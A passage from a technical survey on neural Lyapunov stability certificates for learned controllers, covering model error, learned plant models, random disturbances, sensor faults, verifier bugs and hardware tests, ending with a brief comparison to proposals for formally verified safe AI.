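At −1.50, adaptation raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees. The loop could also lose about 44 per cent of its gain before becoming unstable, compared with 18 per cent without adaptation. The tolerable delay improved less, and for the two mildest failures adaptation slightly reduced it, because the adapted loop reacts faster, which leaves less room for delay.

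These margins describe a controller with frozen weights, because margins are defined only for a system that does not change. Bosworth fixed the weights, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, at their average over each test manoeuvre. The actual weights did not settle, especially after the larger failures. At −1.50, the pilot repeated a manoeuvre that moves the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The loop gain kept rising, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have excited vibrations in the airframe.

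The dead zones should have prevented this. The engineers had set them to 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres without a failure. But at high frequencies no aircraft can follow the stick, so the error exceeded the dead zone and kept changing the weights, although no choice of weights could have removed it. In the derivation above, this means d was smaller than ε̄/k. The weights did stay within their limits, consistent with the proof of boundedness, but the proof did not cover the loop's remaining margin, which mattered here.

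Nguyen reports that the programme also encountered pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response amplify each other. A proof that treats the pilot's command as a given signal cannot rule these out, because the pilot reacts to what the adaptive controller does.

Jacklin lists further reasons why Lyapunov proofs do not satisfy certification authorities. A proof of eventual stability does not guarantee how fast the controller learns, and a damaged aircraft may crash before the learning has finished. It also provides no equivalent of the phase margin for a controller whose gains keep changing. His objection that a proof becomes worthless once damage changes the plant's model seems too strong for adaptive laws, which do not require f to be known and can tolerate an unknown input strength. If the plant is ẋ = f(x) + bu with b > 0, measuring the weight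 error from W/b and scaling its term in V by b gives V̇ = −bkx² + xε. But if damage reverses the sign of b, every correction acts in the wrong direction. Even a change in f alone makes the weight error jump, and the proof continues to hold only if V is still below c afterwards.

In 2008 Jacklin wrote that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civilian airspace, except those that switch between precomputed gains. Ten years later, Nguyen reported that no adaptive flight-control software had yet been certified for commercial airspace. Jacklin and Nguyen both recommend high-fidelity simulation and in-flight monitoring, and *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* calls continual monitoring the most promising way to validate such systems. Nguyen also recommends using as few adaptive parameters as possible, whereas research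 on deep adaptive networks has moved toward using more.

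## Does the guarantee hold outside the mathematical model?

The proofs so far concern equations, and they apply to a real machine only as far as the equations describe it. In the running example, the region of attraction depends heavily on the plant's growth factor. With the plant x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) + u(k) and the controller u = −tanh(x), the region ends just under ±10. If the real plant grows by 20 per cent per step instead of 10, V = x² falls only where tanh|x| > 0.2|x|, and the region ends just under ±5. An engineer who certified |x| ≤ 9 using a growth factor of 1.1 would consider a start at 6 safe, but the real state would go from 6 to 6.20, 6.44 and 6.73, and keep growing.

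A disturbance has a similar effect. Suppose the growth factor is 1.1 after all, but an unknown push of up to 0.5 acts on the state at each step. The worst push always points outwards, so |x| is certain to shrink only where

tanh|x| > 0.1|x| + 0.5.

This holds for states between about 0.64 and just under 5. A state that starts below the upper limit settles within about 0.64 of zero, and a constant push of 0.5 keeps it at that distance. If both errors occur together, the upper limit falls to about 2.42 and the state settles only within 0.79 of zero. The effects add up because the same limited input has to correct both errors. With a growth factor a and pushes of up to d, the upper limit is near (1 − d)/(a − 1).

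### Proofs that cover a set of plants

The most direct remedy is to prove that the same V falls for every plant in an *uncertainty set*, a set that should include the real plant. In the running example, we might allow any growth factor a from 1 to 1.2. For each x, the next state, ax − tanh(x), depends linearly on a, so its magnitude is largest at one end of the range. Checking a = 1 and a = 1.2 therefore covers every value in between and certifies the region up to just under 5.

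Wei and colleagues describe the same shortcut for continuous-time plants whose equations are linear in the uncertain parameters. The verifier then needs to check only the corners of the set, although ten parameters give 1,024 corners. For other plants, they suggest splitting the parameter ranges along with the state, so each parameter adds about as much computation as another state component.

Using one V for the whole set of parameters proves stability even if the parameters jump at every step, as in the switching systems described earlier. Most machines don't need a guarantee this strong, because their parameters, such as the mass of a pendulum, are uncertain but fixed.

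Some errors have no obvious parameter behind them, and then an engineer can only bound their size. Suppose the real next state is within e of the model's prediction ĝ(x), and V has Lipschitz constant L. The error can raise V by at most Le, so it is enough to verify

V(ĝ(x)) < V(x) − Le.

Like the fixed tolerance described earlier, a constant *decrease margin* such as Le can prove only convergence to a band. An error bound that shrinks with the state can prove convergence to zero. In the running example, an error of 0.1 in the growth factor changes the next state by 0.1|x|, which is at most 0.5 for |x| ≤ 5. If we treat this as a constant error of 0.5, we get the region of just under 5 and the band of 0.64, whereas the bound 0.1|x| gives the same region and convergence to zero.

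Wei and colleagues train V and the controller with such a state-dependent bound. Their plant is ẋ = f(x, u) + Gd, where the disturbance d satisfies ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x) for a known function ε. The worst disturbance pushes in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the decrease condition becomes

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x) G‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

outside a small ball around the equilibrium, with ω positive. The result is ultimate boundedness.

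The tests were simulations of six systems, the largest a robot arm with eight state components. One was a pendulum with a sinusoidal disturbance torque and friction that the model leaves out. The invariant region covered 72 to 75 per cent of the box of states, compared with 23 per cent for a linear-quadratic regulator and 29 per cent for the method of Chang and colleagues. However, the disturbance was mild, never exceeding 0.4 newton-metres within the box, or about 4 per cent of gravity's largest torque on the pendulum.

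Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound ε, and they leave finding that bound to others. Guarantees based on the integral quadratic constraints described earlier also depend on a limit on the size of the errors, although these constraints can represent errors with memory, such as those caused by a sluggish actuator.

### Plant models learned from data

If nobody has equations for the plant, a second network can learn them from measurements. Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, do this in continuous time and derive a bound on the network's error. Suppose every pair of state and input lies within δ of a sample. Between the sample and the pair, the plant can change by at most K_f δ and the network by at most K_φ δ, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. If the network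 is wrong by at most α at the samples, its error anywhere is at most

K_f δ + α + K_φ δ.

The most that the learned model's error can add to V̇ is the bound on that error times M, where M is a bound on the gradient of V. The solver dReal then has to prove that V̇, computed with the learned model, is below −β for some β larger than that product.

For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, the model was trained on 9 million samples. With K_f = 3.46, K_φ = 5.20, δ = 0.0005, α = 0.0085 and M = 1.249, the product ((K_f + K_φ)δ + α)M is 0.016, which is below the chosen β of 0.02. The certified region was comparable to the one found with the true equations.

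δ depends on how evenly the samples are spaced. On a regular grid of 9 million points, some states are 0.0007 from the nearest sample, which raises the required margin to 0.018. Randomly placed samples would typically leave a gap of radius 0.0024 somewhere, which would raise the required margin to about 0.037, more than β. The number of samples needed also grows quickly. For a vehicle following a path, the Lipschitz constants are 45 and 108, and the calculation uses δ = 0.0001. Covering just the two state components that closely takes about 100 million grid points, and the input adds a third dimension.

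The whole argument depends on K_f. No finite set of samples can determine it, because an unknown plant could behave differently in a narrow gap between any two of them. Zhou and colleagues assume K_f is known, and for the vehicle they computed it from the true equations. They also assume the plant's linearisation is known, because they need a separate quadratic V close to the equilibrium, where the margin β cannot hold.

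Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, instead use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and large far from it. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a small probability), the true next state is within bσ of the prediction for all states and inputs at once. Replacing e in the decrease margin with bσ, and adding a margin for the gaps in a grid of states, gives a region that is valid with the same probability. Since the plant is deterministic in this setting, the probability refers to whether the model's error bars are right. If they are, every trajectory from the region converges.

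Their algorithm also enlarges the region while the system runs:

1. Compute the certified region of the current controller.
2. Within it, choose the state and input where the prediction is least certain and the next state is still sure to remain in the region.
3. Measure what the plant does there, update the model and improve the controller.

The algorithm needs an initial controller that stabilises some small set of states. In a test on a simulated pendulum, the controller was a ReLU network with two layers of 32 neurons. The starting model's mass was too low and it had no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen.

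The experiment has a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The theoretical value of b is conservative, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2, which makes the error bars reliable at each state separately but not at all states together. A normally distributed error falls within 2σ about 95 per cent of the time. If the errors at ten well-separated states were independent, all ten bounds would hold only 63 per cent of the time. The theoretical b would avoid this, but computing it requires a bound on how large and irregular the unknown part of the plant is, and that bound, like K_f, has to come from outside the data.

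Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, make a stronger assumption and get a stronger result. They suppose that the plant has the form

ẋ = A Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions, such as x₁, sin x₁ and u, and only the matrix A is unknown. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, linear algebra recovers A exactly from as many samples as Z has functions. A Lyapunov function verified for the identified model is then valid for the real plant, with no margin at all. For measurements with errors, they derive conditions that cover every matrix A consistent with the data.

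Extra functions in the list do no harm, but a missing one can invalidate the proof. Suppose the plant in the running example is really 1.1x + 0.002x³ + u and the list contains only x and u. Measurements near zero give a growth factor very close to 1.1, and the proof then certifies nearly every state up to 10, although the true region of attraction ends at about 5.9.

### Random disturbances

A worst-case bound treats every gust as if an opponent had chosen it. A probabilistic model is less pessimistic, but it changes what the theorem promises. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, study systems of the form

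dx = f(x) dt + s(x) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random noise, and s(x) sets its strength. The average rate of change of V is then

LV = ∇V · f + ½ Tr(sᵀ ∇²V s),

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term appears because noise spreads the state out, which raises the average of a bowl-shaped V.

If LV is negative at every state with V < c except the equilibrium, a trajectory from x₀ stays in that set and converges with probability at least

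1 − V(x₀)/c.

V cannot rise on average, so the chance that it climbs from V(x₀) to c is at most V(x₀)/c. This bound can shrink the useful region considerably. With V = x², a 90 per cent guarantee covers only the inner 32 per cent of the interval where LV is negative, and a 99 per cent guarantee covers the inner 10 per cent.

Su and colleagues study systems without a controller. They train V with a stochastic version of Zubov's equation and check the conditions with dReal. Their convergence theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. This is true of noise proportional to the deviation, but not of gusts, which still hit a drone hovering at its target. If we add normally distributed noise of any fixed strength to the running example, no starting state converges to zero. A long enough run of unfavorable disturbances will eventually carry the state beyond 10, though this may take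 an extremely long time.

### Sensors, delay and rounding

Even with a perfect plant model, the controller may act on inaccurate measurements. Suppose its reading of x in the running example is off by up to 0.5. The region of attraction still ends just under 10, because at large x the tanh is saturated and the error barely changes the output. The error matters more near zero, where the state is guaranteed only to settle within about 0.56 of zero.

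A falsified reading is harder to deal with than noise, because an attacker doesn't have to respect a noise bound. Adding a constant 0.5 to every reading makes the loop settle at −0.56 while the reading is −0.06. An offset above about 7.7 leaves the loop with no stable equilibrium. If the sensor always reads zero, the controller does nothing and the plant's state grows by 10 per cent per step.

Yang and colleagues assume that the plant model and the sensor readings are exact in their proofs for controllers with limited sensors, though they allow the initial estimate of the state to be wrong.

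Delay can make a stable loop unstable. If the controller in the running example uses the reading from one step earlier, the eigenvalues of the linearised loop have magnitude exactly 1, so convergence near the origin is no longer exponential. With a delay of two steps, the largest eigenvalue magnitude is 1.16, so the origin is unstable. A proof can cover a known delay if the state includes the stored readings, but verification then takes more computation.

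A continuous-time proof also assumes that the controller reacts at every instant. For the plant ẋ = u with u = −gx, every positive gain g gives a stable loop. But a computer that updates u only every T seconds produces x(k+1) = (1 − gT) x(k), which diverges if gT > 2.

Rounding usually has a milder effect. If the computer rounds the running example's output to the nearest multiple of 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 and the state ends up within about 0.056 of zero. It no longer converges to zero, because the output rounds to zero whenever tanh|x| is below 0.05, and the state then grows until the output is nonzero again.

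Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which moves the edge of the region. If the output weight of 1 becomes 0.98, the region ends near 9.8, and a certificate for |x| ≤ 9.9 is false. Verifying the network with its rounded weights avoids this error, because the machine will run that version.

### Faults in the verifier

The program that checks the proof can also be wrong. The clearest case is Wu and colleagues' verification of a six-state aircraft model. It was supposed to cover every state whose components lie between −1 and 1, except for a small cube where all components are below 0.1 in magnitude. To exclude the cube, the code should have tested whether the largest component was at least 0.1 in magnitude, but Yang and colleagues found that it tested the smallest one.

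The code therefore skipped every state in which at least one component was close to zero. Those states make up 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent, of the box, whereas the intended cube is a millionth of it. Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with the faulty code. After Wu and colleagues corrected it, training on the aircraft no longer finished successfully.

The program reported a successful verification, so nothing in its output would have revealed the error. Other failures are visible, so although those runs prove nothing, they don't mislead anyone. When Wei and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their own decrease condition, it returned invalid numbers for four of the six systems and stopped with an internal error on the robot arm.

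Rounding inside the verifier can be harder to notice. Near 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so a verifier that uses them rounds the edge of the running example's region, 9.99999996, to 10. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used such errors to find inputs that fooled image classifiers, even though a verifier had declared the classifiers robust on those inputs. A verifier can avoid the problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this makes it somewhat slower.

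A correct verifier may also be checking a simplified plant. In one benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small ReLU network trained to imitate a planar quadrotor replaces the quadrotor's equations. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a proof applies only to that network's imitation of the quadrotor unless someone also bounds the imitation's error. *Hyperlyve* (2026) instead divides the state space into regions where a ReLU Lyapunov function is linear and tests the exact smooth plant on each region.

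Mathematicians can address part of the problem with a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from stated rules. Cohen and Rouhling (2017) used the proof assistant Coq to check LaSalle's theorem, and Rouhling (2018) used it to check a stabilising controller for the inverted pendulum. A proof assistant would have rejected Bof and colleagues' incomplete argument about sublevel sets.

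But a checked theorem proves only that convergence follows if V falls throughout the region. It would not have caught the error in the aircraft code, which concerned where V falls. To catch such an error, the verifier would have to output a list of boxes and bounds, and a small, separately checked program would have to confirm that the bounds are correct and the boxes cover the whole region. Even then, someone has to make sure that the equations describe the real machine.

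### Hardware tests

The studies described above that compute a region of attraction for a neural controller, by Yang, Wei, Zhou, Berkenkamp and their colleagues, report only simulated tests. A simulator that runs the same equations as the proof cannot reveal an error in those equations. The pendulum test by Berkenkamp and colleagues is more informative about such errors because the simulated pendulum differed from the initial model.

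Related designs have flown. The F-15 flights tested networks that kept learning, but the proof behind them guaranteed only bounded errors and gave no numerical region. *Neural Lander* (Shi et al., 2019) describes landing a real drone using a network that had learned the air forces near the ground. Its proof shows that the tracking error shrinks to a band, provided the network's prediction error has a known bound. The network supplies part of the plant model, and a conventional controller steers the drone.

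A hardware test can check the assumption on which a robust proof depends, that the model's prediction of the next state is never off by more than a bound e. At every step, an engineer can compare the measured next state with the prediction. If they differ by more than e plus the sensor error, the certificate no longer applies, even if the machine is still behaving well. A successful test would not prove that the certified region is correct, for the same reason that simulations cannot.

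### What stability leaves open

A stable controller does not necessarily perform well. Wei and colleagues started their pendulum from 200 states on the edge of the verified region and measured how long it took to settle. The average was 11.4 seconds with the linear-quadratic regulator, 8.5 with the controller of Chang and colleagues, and 9.7 with their own. Their controller had by far the largest invariant region and used the least control effort, but it settled more slowly than that of Chang and colleagues.

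Convergence does not rule out a collision on the way. The lidar quadrotor of Yang and colleagues provably returns to its cruising height, but its horizontal position is not part of the state, so the proof does not rule out flying into a wall. If the obstacle can be described in terms of the state, the system avoids it by starting in a sublevel set of V that does not touch the obstacle, because no trajectory leaves the set. For example, with V = ‖x‖² and an obstacle at distance 3 from the origin, any region V ≤ c with c below 9 is safe. When such a region is too small, engineers can look for a *barrier function*, which proves that trajectories never enter a forbidden set but does not require them to converge.

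The proof also shows only that the system settles at its target, not that the target is a good one. A heating system that provably settles at 40 degrees is stable, even if that is too hot for the room. Likewise, a drone's Lyapunov function is still valid if an error in the map puts the target height inside a hill.

Some researchers want to extend similar guarantees to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves, within the model, that the system meets the specification. Critics such as Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, object that the first two parts are missing, because nobody can model people, biology or society precisely enough for such a proof to establish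 much about the real world. Experience with controllers supports the critics' view that the main difficulty is modelling the world accurately enough. Even for a pendulum, which has a few well-tested equations and a single target point, the certificate depends on an error bound that the proof cannot supply. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow the world model to include uncertainty, much as an uncertainty set does for a plant. But a wider set reduces what can be certified, and for an AI system acting in society it might have to be so wide that no useful guarantee remains.
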